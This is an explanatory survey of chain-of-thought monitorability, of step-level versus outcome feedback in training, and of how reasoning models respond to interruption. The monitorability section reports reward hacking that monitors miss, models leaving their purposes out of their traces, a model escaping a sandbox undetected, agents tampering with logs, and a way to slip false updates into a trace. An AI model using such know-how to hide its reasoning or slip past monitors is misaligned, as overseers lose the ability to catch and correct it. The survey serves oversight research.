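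Monitoring can also fail when a model needs its reasoning trace to complete a task. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, compares the trace to a notebook kept by someone plotting a revolution who knows that the secret police will read it. The plotter never mentions the plot but can still use the notebook to keep track of train times. Similarly, a model could write out the difficult but innocent parts of a harmful task and leave out their purpose. Korbak and colleagues accept that this is possible. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) therefore distinguishes several levels of necessity instead of classing traces as just necessary or unnecessary.

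### How researchers measure monitorability

Many researchers measure monitorability with tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by Guan and others at OpenAI. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the word more broadly, to cover evidence from actions and outputs as well as reasoning.

*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) applies six of these tests to 12 models. In each, a separate monitor reads the trace and the task but not the final answer. Some tests add an outside influence, such as a hint about the answer to a science question, and the monitor judges whether that influence affected the response. In one test, the monitor identifies which theorems the model used in a proof. In another, the task lacks necessary information, and the monitor predicts whether the model will admit this or give a misleading answer.

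A common score multiplies the share of bad runs that the monitor flags (the true-positive rate, TPR) by the share of sound runs that it leaves alone (the true-negative rate, TNR):

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}.$$

A monitor that flags 80% of bad runs and passes 90% of sound ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0.

An alarm is less likely to be genuine when misbehaviour is rare, even though the monitor's score stays the same. If one run in 1,000 is bad, the monitor above will flag 800 bad runs and 99,900 sound ones in every million, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is genuine. People could not investigate every alarm. Korbak and colleagues note that such a monitor can still be useful if the overseer responds to an alarm by having the model generate a different action, which takes few resources.

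A low score can also result from a weakness in the monitor. Yan and colleagues trained a small monitor, OwlSight, without changing the models it monitored. When they used it to look for broad types of behaviour, such as privacy leaks, it averaged 0.67, compared with 0.55 for the best general-purpose model they tested. But on reward hacking it scored 0.41, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.58.

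Less demanding measures examine the trace itself. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) has a language model rate traces for legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the trace includes the steps needed to reach the answer). A trace could score well on both and still omit the real reason for the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions that must all hold, with a separate indicator for each. If several indicators fail together, developers should look first at the earliest condition that failed.

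### What training does to the trace

Baker and his co-authors also tested the effect of penalising suspicious reasoning during training. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) lists this work among several studies in which training a model against a monitor made its traces less revealing. These results are the main reason for leaving the trace out of the reward.

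Pressure can also reach the trace indirectly. Korbak and colleagues mention that length penalties may lead a model to skip important steps, and that training on answers may affect the trace because the same network writes both. Showing traces to customers would let more people spot problems, but it would also give developers a commercial reason to make them presentable, so the paper doesn't recommend for or against it.

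Yan and Hewitt's own experiment shows that traces can be uninformative even when the reward depends only on the answer. They took three openly available models and trained two versions of each on three tasks. One version's reward matched the instructions, while the other's favoured something else. A monitor then read the instructions and the trace, and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task.

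| Task | What the flawed reward favoured | Reward hacking after training | Monitorability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% | 0.08–0.31 |
| Compare two equally good answers | Preferring the one by Google's Gemini | 93–100% | 0.01–0.04 |
| Write a program that passes all tests | Passing some tests and failing others | 59–67% | 0.00–0.27 |

The ranges cover the three models, and the score is g-mean² adjusted for hacks that would have happened anyway. On average, the monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks. In the first task, models wrote mainly about staying within the length limit, then produced answers up to three times too long. The researchers attribute this to models reasoning mostly about their prompts, which never mention the flawed reward.

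The monitor did not see the answers, which made its task harder than it would often be in practice. Counting words would have caught every hack in the first task, and running all the tests would have caught those in the third. The bias towards Gemini would be harder to spot from a single answer, but someone could find it by comparing many. The experiment therefore shows that trace monitoring can't replace checks on results, even if developers never penalise the reasoning.

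Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy. They gave a language model examples of high- and low-scoring attempts, had it guess what the reward favoured, and added that guess to the prompt during further training. The models then discussed the flawed reward openly, and monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. *Monitorability Is Trainable* instead rewards traces for being informative about the output. The researchers first degraded the traces of three models, one of them by training against a monitor, and their method then improved monitorability in all three.

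These results weaken the case for leaving the trace completely alone. A developer may be able to train a model to write more informative traces without rewarding it for sounding innocent. Korbak and colleagues also think a developer might reasonably supervise the steps of reasoning if doing so greatly improved the model's behaviour and only slightly reduced its monitorability.

### How much pressure is too much

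OpenAI has discovered that the programs grading some of its recent models during training accidentally had access to the models' traces. The company concluded that this was unlikely to have done much harm. The access had no easily measured effect on the grades, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its monitorability score.

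Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed, but its *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how the damage could have escaped both checks. Suppose a model's trace mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected runs, and the grader marked down only those runs. The model might learn to stop mentioning that wish, while the average grade and the monitorability score barely changed. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so this would involve about 15 runs in every million.

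The reviewer thought there was perhaps a 3% chance that the accident had taught models to suppress such statements. Published experiments do not settle the question, because OpenAI's training is so large that even the tiny fraction that was affected could exceed the amount of training in most research on the subject. OpenAI also ran further experiments, all but one with more affected samples than any released model, but these were tests of other features of the trace, such as how confident it sounded.

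### Reasoning that leaves no trace

Even if developers protect the trace from pressure, models may come to depend on it less. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a report for the AI Security Institute (AISI), draws on interviews with 25 experts and identifies more than twenty ways oversight could deteriorate. It describes traces as the most informative signal available to monitors, and actions as a minimum that is not enough on its own.

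By December, AISI had tested newer models. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had managed only six-minute problems. When AISI first tested Astra, it warned that the result might be too high because the model could have seen some of the problems in training.

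OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the ability to work without a written trace to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Models with lower perplexity, meaning they predict text better, can do more without a trace. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of this relationship. If it continues to hold, monitorability will decline as a side effect of improving models, even if no one penalises the trace.

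The design of the network also affects how much of the reasoning can be read. Fortune (2026) reported in September that part of Astra uses "recurrent depth", in which the model passes information through some of the same layers repeatedly before it writes the next token. Some reasoning steps then never appear in the text. OpenAI attributes Astra's lower monitorability to greater intelligence rather than recurrent depth. *Astra is hard to monitor* questions this explanation because monitorability dropped much more than earlier trends suggested.

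Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in the trace. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' poor control as reassuring, because a model that can't control its trace will struggle to hide anything there. When OpenAI later tested traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking controlled them as instructed 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. OpenAI's study of the model lifecycle found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase this control.

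A model that can control its reasoning might not use that ability to hide anything. When AISI tested for control, it told the models explicitly what to leave out, and its report gives no figures for how often they leave things out in ordinary use. Even with instructions, recent models had trouble sustaining control over tens of thousands of words. *The First Few Tokens Matter* also found that the relationship between control and monitorability varied with the instruction and the test.

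Traces therefore remain useful for long tasks. Astra could solve a mathematics problem while working on another task, but a monitor given both its reasoning and its actions always detected this. OpenAI's agents have also tried to tamper with their own activity logs, and their traces revealed it.

Watching actions alone is a less reliable alternative. AISI told models to escape from a sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest simulated sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

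AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* notes that experts disagree about whether monitoring actions, along with measures such as blocking or undoing them, will be enough to prevent harm. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that the company now monitors all external use of Astra in which the model has access to tools, and that its monitor reads both the trace and the actions. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI has promised not to accept a decline in monitoring "beyond a limit", but has not said what the limit is.

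### Whether stopping a run has the same effect as training

The objection that steering spoils the trace as evidence is well supported for penalties in training, but it applies much less clearly to an overseer who stops or corrects a model in use.

Stopping an agent once doesn't change the model. If Grigorev had halted his agent because its trace mentioned deleting the database, that alone would not have taught it to leave such plans out of its trace.

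A model can still react to oversight within a session. OpenAI found that when Astra was doing something a monitor would object to, mentioning the monitor could make its trace disproportionately shorter. This happens without retraining, and a developer can presumably reverse it by removing the mention. But models may also suspect, without being told, that someone is watching. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

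OpenAI's finding is about announcing a monitor, and actually stopping an agent might have a stronger or weaker effect. After a stop, the agent's context may include the interrupted action and the user's objection, and the agent could write less for the rest of the session. An experiment could test this by stopping some runs because of their traces and others at random, then comparing how much the later traces reveal.

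Stopping runs because of what their reasoning shows can still steer the reasoning of later models if the developer trains on the runs that remain. Suppose an agent cheats in 20 of 1,000 runs and writes down its plan in ten of them. A monitor reads the traces and stops those ten, and the developer trains the next model to imitate the 990 runs that finished. The cheating rate in the training data is about half what it was, but none of the remaining examples of cheating includes a written plan, even though no one penalised the trace.

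A developer could avoid this bias by letting the monitor flag runs without stopping them, and choosing the training data by results alone. That would be reasonable in a test environment, but not where the runs could delete a customer's database. Alternatively, the developer could exclude data from monitored work, but would lose many realistic examples.

Stopping an attempt during reinforcement learning puts more direct pressure on the reasoning. If a monitor stops an attempt because of its trace, and the unfinished attempt receives no reward, the stop trains the model as a penalty on the trace would, even if it is called a safety measure. A correction based only on an action, such as editing the wrong file, puts less direct pressure on the reasoning because it doesn't depend on the trace.

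The effects can also pass from one model to the next. Redwood Research points out that OpenAI sometimes trains models on earlier models' outputs, so a later model may inherit uninformative traces even if its own training never penalises its traces. *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests another route, since pretraining text may now include many descriptions of AI companies reading traces.

The strength of these indirect effects is uncertain. Korbak and colleagues left open how much pressure a trace can withstand, and OpenAI's accidental grading shows how hard it is to find out afterwards. A more direct test would train one copy of a model on runs that passed a trace monitor and another copy on runs chosen without reference to the trace, then compare their monitorability. It would have to check for rare but serious statements, such as a wish for power, because their disappearance might not show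 up in an average score.

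## Whether feedback on steps teaches more than feedback on results

A model can learn to give more correct answers without reasoning any better. Whether feedback on steps is worth making the model somewhat harder to monitor therefore depends partly on which of these the developer wants to improve.

### The first experiments

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) measures two kinds of mistake in a 70-billion-parameter model trained at DeepMind on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Final-answer error is the share of problems the model gets wrong. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose working contains at least one faulty step, as judged by human annotators. In one example, the model correctly calculates that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, but its working includes the claim that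 he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

The outcome-based model learned from its own solutions, keeping only those that reached the right answer. The process-based model learned to imitate full solutions written by people. In the test, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem and gave its most common answer.

| Training | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
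| Human-written steps | 22.3% | 11.4% |

The two models' answers were almost equally good, although the outcome-based model needed only one to four tokens of human labelling per question instead of hundreds. Its reasoning was worse, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. The trace error rates are 32% for the outcome-based model and 18% for the process-based model if one annotator's objection counts as an error, and 8% and 5% if both must object.

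The team also trained two reward models to score solutions, an outcome reward model and a step-level (process) reward model. To train the step-level model, annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which produced 9,856 step labels. The two reward models were about equally good at picking from the process-based model's solutions. Final-answer error was 14.8% with the outcome reward model and 14.1% with the step-level model, and trace error was 4.4% and 3.5%, respectively.

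The outcome reward model had apparently learned to check steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% with the outcome labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for it to learn than working out the answer. Training the outcome-based model against this reward model, instead of a check of the answer alone, reduced its trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%.

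*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared feedback on steps with feedback on results at OpenAI. It used GPT-4, a harder set of problems called MATH, and about 80 times as many labels as an earlier study. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, stopping at the first mistake in each solution. Compared with a reliable outcome label, these labels add only the location of the first mistake in a wrong solution.

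The step-level reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities, so one doubtful step lowers the whole score. Ten steps at 0.98 score 0.82, while nine at 0.99 and one at 0.5 score 0.46. When the model picked the best of many solutions, it chose a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems. It did better than an outcome reward model or a majority vote, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for the majority vote.

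Those two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller, controlled comparison in which the large step-level model replaced the human labellers. Training on step labels worked better at every amount of data. Outcome labels from the large model, which can reject solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning, also worked noticeably better than labels from an answer check. Outcome feedback was therefore weaker partly because it rewarded such solutions.

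Lightman and colleagues showed that a reward model trained on step labels is better at judging finished solutions than one trained on result labels. They did not use either reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, so they did not show that step labels improve a model's reasoning.

### What the theory assumes

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that outcome data is not inherently much harder to learn from. They assume that the total reward is the sum of rewards for the individual steps. A learner can then look for step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals. Up to a constant, the error in its estimate of how well a new policy would do is at most

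$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of recorded attempts, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and $\delta$ is the allowed chance that the bound fails. $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which the new policy takes any action in any situation more often than the recorded attempts did.

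Suppose a task has two steps, choosing A or B and then C or D. The recorded totals are 1 for AC, 0.5 for AD, 0.5 for BC and 0 for BD. A learner that sees only these totals can work out that A is worth 0.5 more than B and that C is worth 0.5 more than D, so it chooses AC. It can't tell how much each step contributed to the total, because adding 0.1 to A and B and subtracting 0.1 from C and D gives the same totals, but this doesn't affect its choice of policy. The theorem therefore guarantees good estimates of a policy's value, but not that the learner can find the faulty step in a failed attempt.

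*The Critical Horizon* proves that if every later step blurs the difference between good and bad reasoning, each one leaves at most a fraction $\eta$ of the outcome's information about the original step. The number of outcomes needed to tell a good step from a bad one then grows at least as fast as $(1/\eta)^k$, where $k$ is the number of later steps.

For example, suppose reasoning is either on track or off track, and each later step has a 10% chance of switching it, by introducing an error or repairing one. The paper's formula for a two-state chain gives $\eta = (1 - 2 \times 0.1)^2 = 0.64$.

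| Later steps | Chance of success after a good step | Chance of success after a bad step | Relative number of outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75.6% | 24.4% | 4 |
| 10 | 55.4% | 44.6% | 87 |
| 20 | 50.6% | 49.4% | 7,500 |

The two results don't conflict in this chain. With 20 steps still to come, a learner needs thousands of outcomes to judge the first step because getting it wrong lowers the chance of success by only about one percentage point. This difficulty matters little to an overseer who wants right answers, but it is a serious problem for one who wants every step to be valid.

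Long tasks where a single error is fatal are harder. Suppose the recorded attempts get each step right 90% of the time and never repair an error. Over 100 steps, about one attempt in 38,000 succeeds. A flawless policy would always be on track at the end, so $C$ is about 38,000, and the learner needs that many times more data for the same guarantee. At 99% accuracy per step, $C$ is only 2.7. *The Critical Horizon* says its setting falls outside the one studied by Jia and colleagues because coverage gets exponentially worse as such tasks get longer. Step labels would still help, since they show how far each failed attempt got before its first error.

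The optimistic result is also harder to apply to language models. Jia and colleagues note that if the "situation" is all the text written so far, covering the situations means covering whole attempts, which can require exponentially more data. Their bound is then useful only if the learner can treat different wordings of the same idea as one situation. *The Critical Horizon* assumes this is possible but tests its prediction of fading signals only on artificial chains.

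Making many attempts from the same starting point has limited benefit because the attempts tend to share errors. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.2, 500 attempts are only as useful as about five independent ones. On GSM8K, the paper measured a correlation of about 0.49, which limits the benefit to that of about two independent attempts, however many are made. Labelling some of the steps is more effective because a step's effect then needs to stay visible only until the next label. If all steps blur the signal equally, spacing the labels evenly makes the hardest step as easy to judge as possible.

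### Evidence from 2026

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, used step rewards to train the model that solves the problems. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with half a billion parameters, on GSM8K with several rewards. The process reward was the share of steps whose calculations matched a reference solution, with a penalty for excessive length.

| Reward | Correct answers | Valid traces, on 45 problems |
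|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 33.1% | 56% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% | not reported |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% | not reported |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% |

Step feedback clearly produced more correct answers. According to the paper's abstract, it also produced more valid reasoning, but in the paper's own figures, process-only training had the lowest share of valid traces, at 22%. That is only ten of 45 problems, so the estimate is rough. The process-only model tended to write long solutions that contradicted themselves. Its reward was based on matching calculations, not on whether the argument was coherent.

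Uesato and colleagues found almost the reverse, with step feedback improving the reasoning but barely changing the answers. Step feedback meant imitating complete human solutions in one experiment and matching individual calculations in the other. Palandye and colleagues' process reward also contained more information than their outcome reward, since it drew on the whole reference solution. A larger model that already solves most problems might gain less from that extra information.

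In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that a model can learn to judge steps without being trained on step labels. Their verifier reasons in writing about a proposed solution, labels each step as right or wrong, and predicts whether the solution succeeds. Only this prediction affects the reward. After training on 3,200 solutions, a four-billion-parameter verifier improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step or recognise that there is none. A similar verifier that labelled steps without reasoning first gained less than one point.

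The method works when steps and outcomes are tightly coupled. The paper expresses this as

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \ge H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R).$$

The left side is the information that the verifier's written reasoning $Z$ adds about the true step labels $Y$, beyond its first reading of the solution, $R$. The right side is the initial uncertainty about the outcome $D$, minus a term for the verifier's error rate $P_e$, minus the uncertainty that would remain even if someone knew which steps were right.

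Suppose the outcome is initially as uncertain as a coin toss, which is 1 bit, and the verifier is wrong 5% of the time, which subtracts 0.29 bits. In mathematics, knowing the step labels might leave only 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the outcome. Subtracting this as well, the reasoning must contain at least 0.61 bits of information about the steps. If the labels left 0.7 bits of uncertainty instead, that minimum would fall to about 0.01 bits.

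Agent tasks are closer to the second case. An agent may fail because it never looked something up, even though none of its actions was clearly wrong. On a benchmark of such tasks, the method raised accuracy at finding the first error by only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points. The method's success also depends on more than coupling. In mathematics, one weaker model got better at predicting outcomes, but its step labels improved briefly and then got worse. Fan and colleagues suspect that it had learned a shortcut for predicting the outcome.

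Getting better at finding errors improved the choice of answers only slightly. When the best verifier picked one of eight solutions to each problem, it was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 72.8% before training. Picking a correct solution whenever there was one would have scored 78.1%.

### Problems with step labels

Labelling steps takes a lot of skilled work, and people often disagree about the labels. Uesato and colleagues removed about 20% of their labelled data because the annotators were unreliable or the problems were ambiguous. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes one of several attempts to produce the labels automatically.

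A common way to label steps automatically is to have a model continue from a given step many times and record how often it reaches the right answer. The label therefore uses outcomes to estimate the model's chance of success from that point, which can be high after a wrong step if the model tends to notice the mistake, or low after a correct step if the rest of the problem is hard. Fan and colleagues list two reward models built on the same seven-billion-parameter base. The one trained on human labels scored 56.5 on ProcessBench, and the one trained on automatic labels scored 28.9.

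Jia and colleagues show that it also matters how a developer uses such estimates. Suppose the chance of success starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.8, then 0.7, then 1 as the model finishes correctly. Rewarding the changes gives 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.5, which is the outcome minus the starting chance. Any other path from the same start to a correct answer gets the same total, so the model gains nothing by taking extra steps. Rewarding the chances themselves gives 0.8 + 0.7 + 1 = 2.5, and a model could get more by taking extra steps while its chance of success is high. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding changes preserves the best policy if the estimates are accurate, while rewarding the chances can lead to a worse one.

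A model can also exploit the mistakes of a learned step-level scorer, as DeepSeek feared when it chose outcome rewards. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on such scores can learn patterns that score well without reasoning any better. Lightman and colleagues could not observe this because they used their reward model only to choose between solutions. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned scorer with fixed checks on each step, such as whether an operation's input and output have the declared types. A correct type check catches every type mismatch, but a model can still pass it with a wrong operation that has the right types.

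Step-level scorers may also fail on unfamiliar problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that existing scorers typically don't generalise to mathematics harder than GSM8K and MATH. The automatically labelled reward model above scored 62.5 on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench and 7.7 on its hardest part. The verifier trained by Fan and colleagues dropped much less, from 89.5 to 80.0.

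Even a careful checker may blame the wrong step, because errors often become visible only after they have affected later work. If an agent chooses the wrong exchange rate for an invoice, the choice may look reasonable until an implausible total appears several steps later. A checker who marked the calculation of the total as the error would penalise correct arithmetic and leave the choice of exchange rate uncorrected.

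*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that checks whether each step follows from what came before and supports what comes next, then tries repairing the suspect steps. With four language models, the method found the first error in 68% to 81% of faulty GSM8K solutions, but in only 27% to 42% of medical traces with planted errors. It raised false alarms on 13% to 51% of the sound medical traces. On an arithmetic task of adjustable length, its accuracy fell from 98% to 57% as the number of steps grew. The earlier calculation in favour of checking each step assumed perfect checks, but these were far from perfect, especially outside mathematics.

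### How far the results from mathematics carry over

The evidence favours outcome feedback for training capable models to give correct answers to problems that a program can check. Uesato and colleagues found that it gave nearly the same accuracy as step feedback with much less labelling, and DeepSeek used it to train R1-Zero to solve competition problems. The evidence favours step feedback for choosing between finished solutions and for training very small models. Step feedback also has an advantage where people need to rely on the reasoning itself, as in teaching, provided the labels measure whether the steps are valid.

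Uesato and colleagues expect feedback on steps and feedback on results to agree more closely in mathematics than elsewhere. A wrong step in a calculation usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding correct answers indirectly rewards sound steps. But an assistant trained on users' satisfaction ratings might raise its ratings by manipulating the users. Results from mathematics may therefore make outcome feedback look safer than it would be for training such an assistant.

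They may also make step feedback look easier to provide. In agent tasks, according to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so developers have to estimate this from the eventual outcome. Researchers have built step-level verifiers for science and medicine, and *BioPRM* (2026) adds one for biological protocols. Such a verifier could help a person find mistakes in a protocol. Training a model on its scores needs separate evidence, since a verifier can get much better at finding errors without getting much better at choosing answers.

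Outcome feedback is the practical choice when the result can be measured well but few people understand the steps. Uesato and colleagues give the example of chip layout, where a program can measure power consumption and area, but judging each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge.

Step feedback may be the only kind available for thirty-year forecasts and other work whose results nobody can measure in time, but no direct comparison can show how well it works there. Researchers could test it indirectly by training one model on experts' judgements of its reasoning about past events and another on whether its forecasts of those events came true. Neither model's training text could include what happened, and the experts would have to judge the reasoning without knowing the outcomes. Scoring both models on later events would show how much accuracy is lost when outcomes are unavailable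 for training.

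## Whether models respond soundly when interrupted or redirected

Developers mostly train reasoning models to work from question to answer without interruption, so an overseer who intervenes partway through has to rely on how the model responds to something unfamiliar. The overseer may want the model to stop, hurry or consider new information, and experiments have found a different fault in each case.

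### Stopping a model in the middle of its reasoning

Wu and colleagues first let a model finish its reasoning on a problem. They then kept only the first fraction $X$ of the trace, added an interruption $i$, and had the model carry on from there. They measured accuracy after the interruption as

$$A_i(X) = \Pr[a' = a^* \mid X, i],$$

where $a'$ is the model's new answer and $a^*$ is the correct one. They cut the traces at points from 10% to 90% of their length, using GSM8K, MATH, the AIME competition problems and a set of programming problems called LiveCodeBench.

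In a hard stop, the researchers closed the reasoning section so that the model had to answer. On average, the models behaved almost like anytime algorithms, with later stops giving more accurate answers. Exceptions included Mistral's Magistral model, which did slightly better on programming problems when stopped late than when left alone. The effect of a stop also depended on the problem's difficulty. On the AIME problems with the shortest traces, a stop had almost no effect on three of the models. It reduced accuracy on problems with medium-length traces and made little difference on those with the longest traces, which the models usually got wrong anyway.

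Stopping the model early on a hard problem often made its answer longer, sometimes ten times as long as its answer after full reasoning. Wu and colleagues call this "reasoning leakage" because the model keeps reasoning in the space meant for the answer. One program written after a hard stop contains dozens of lines of comments in which the model tries out conditions, rejects them and writes "I'm stuck" before settling on one. When the researchers also forced the model to begin its answer in the required format, its mathematics answers became shorter but less accurate. This had little effect in programming, where the model could still reason in the comments.

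Stopping a model's reasoning early saves fewer tokens when the reasoning leaks into the answer. Suppose a model normally writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer. Stopping the reasoning after 1,000 tokens would save 86% of the total if the answer stayed the same length, but only 43% if the answer grew to 5,000 tokens. An overseer who wants a prompt answer therefore has to limit the answer's length as well, and a monitor that reads only the reasoning section will miss any reasoning that has moved into the answer.

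The smallest model in the study, Qwen3-1.7B, sometimes answered first and reasoned afterwards. In one problem, Chris is 4, Ben is twice his age and Caroline is three times Ben's age. The researchers stopped the model while it was still discussing the problem's wording. It gave Caroline's age as 12, then worked through the problem and arrived at 24, so a program that accepted the first answer would have recorded the wrong one.

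### Asking a model to hurry

An overseer who needs an answer soon can ask the model to speed up instead of stopping it. Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B generally wrote less when asked, while Magistral changed little. On easy problems, writing less did not harm accuracy. But when the request came near the end of the reasoning trace, the model sometimes used more tokens discussing it than it would have needed to finish.

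On the harder problems, some models stopped reasoning almost immediately when asked to hurry. Wu and colleagues call this "panic", which they define as ending the reasoning after using less than 1% of the space left. Accuracy fell by up to 30%, and most of the loss came from these cases. GPT-OSS-20B did this in 31% of AIME runs when the request came 30% of the way through, but in only 5% when it came at 90%. The rate was higher for the larger GPT-OSS-120B, at 53% compared with 31%, so a more capable model does not necessarily respond better to being hurried.

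One example concerns a lottery in which a player picks four numbers out of ten. The problem asks for the chance of winning the grand prize, given that the player has won some prize. GPT-OSS had already found that 115 of the 210 possible draws win a prize and was checking the count when the request arrived. It had everything it needed for the answer:

$$\frac{1/210}{115/210} = \frac{1}{115}.$$

In its hurry it wrote 1/105. Stopping its check had not cost the model any information, but the rushed answer introduced a new mistake.

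The wording of the request may have contributed to this. The researchers inserted it into the trace in the model's own voice, as a promise to deliver the solution "without delay". A model that continues from such a promise may end its reasoning simply because the promise is there. They also tried Chain of Draft, which asks for very brief reasoning throughout and requires no training. It raised the rate of panic in Qwen3-8B from 4% to 13% of AIME runs.

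### Giving a model new information

To test redirection, Wu and colleagues altered the details of each problem and then corrected them partway through the model's reasoning. For example, a model might first be asked for the smallest possible perimeter of a triangle with two sides of 10 and a third side of prime length. The answer is 22. The model is then told that the two sides are 8, that the third can be any whole number, and that it should find the largest perimeter, so the right answer becomes 8 + 8 + 15 = 31. Without the correction, the models almost never gave the answers to the original problems, so they were not simply recalling published solutions.

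Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late in the reasoning. The most common fault was what the researchers call "self-doubt", in which the model questions whether the correction is genuine and returns to the original problem, even though it had been instructed to expect updates. They estimate that it accounted for roughly 80% of the errors after corrections made 30% of the way through the reasoning. It was more common in mathematics than in programming, and GPT-OSS showed little of it.

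The researchers surrounded the correction with a few sentences in the model's voice, including "I have verified that the update is provided by the user" and a statement that it now needed to revise its reasoning. This removed the loss on GSM8K and MATH and reduced it on AIME and LiveCodeBench, although Qwen3 still had trouble with programming. A paraphrase of the added sentences worked about as well. Sending the correction as an ordinary user message was slightly less effective than adding these sentences, but better than inserting the correction without explanation.

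With this guidance, the models also benefited from some of their earlier work. Restarting after 70% of a trace would take about 170% of the original reasoning, but GPT-OSS never needed more than 110% on the programming problems. Its accuracy did not depend on when the correction came. A sound correction can therefore take less reasoning than a restart, at least for some models and tasks.

But every correction in the benchmark was genuine and necessary, so the model was always right to believe it. Outside a benchmark, a model may be right to question an unexplained change to its task. The helpful sentence describes a check that the model never carried out, and an attacker who could write into the trace could insert the same sentence before a false update. A fuller test would mix genuine corrections with false ones and score the model on how well it tells them apart.

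Wu and colleagues could test true interruptions only on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because companies with closed models do not let outsiders edit a trace in progress. As a substitute, they turned off GPT-5.4-Mini's internal reasoning and had it write its working in the visible answer. All three faults appeared, but the model performed far below its normal level, so the result is weak evidence of how it would respond with internal reasoning turned on.

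### Redirecting an agent between actions

Outsiders can test closed models as agents, because they can send a new message between two actions. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents during 165 web tasks, such as finding a route or managing an online shop. They changed each initial request so that something in it was missing, wrong or unnecessary, then sent the correction partway through the task.

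| Correction arrives after | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 13.9% | 13.3% |
| 20% of the original run | 47.3% | 47.3% |
| 40% | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| 60% | 54.5% | 41.2% |
| 80% | 57.0% | 42.4% |

Opus did better with later corrections, unlike the models in the mathematics tests. The tasks may explain part of the difference. A web agent can often keep using the right page once it has found it, but changing a number in a mathematics problem may invalidate every line that depends on it. The gap between Opus and Sonnet also suggests that some models are better than others at reusing earlier work.

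These figures show that both models used the corrections, but not how much the interruption itself hurt their performance. To measure that, the researchers would have needed to give the same agents the complete request from the start. Repeated corrections seem harder to handle. In a set of tasks that needed three corrections, Opus succeeded 41.8% of the time after receiving all of them.

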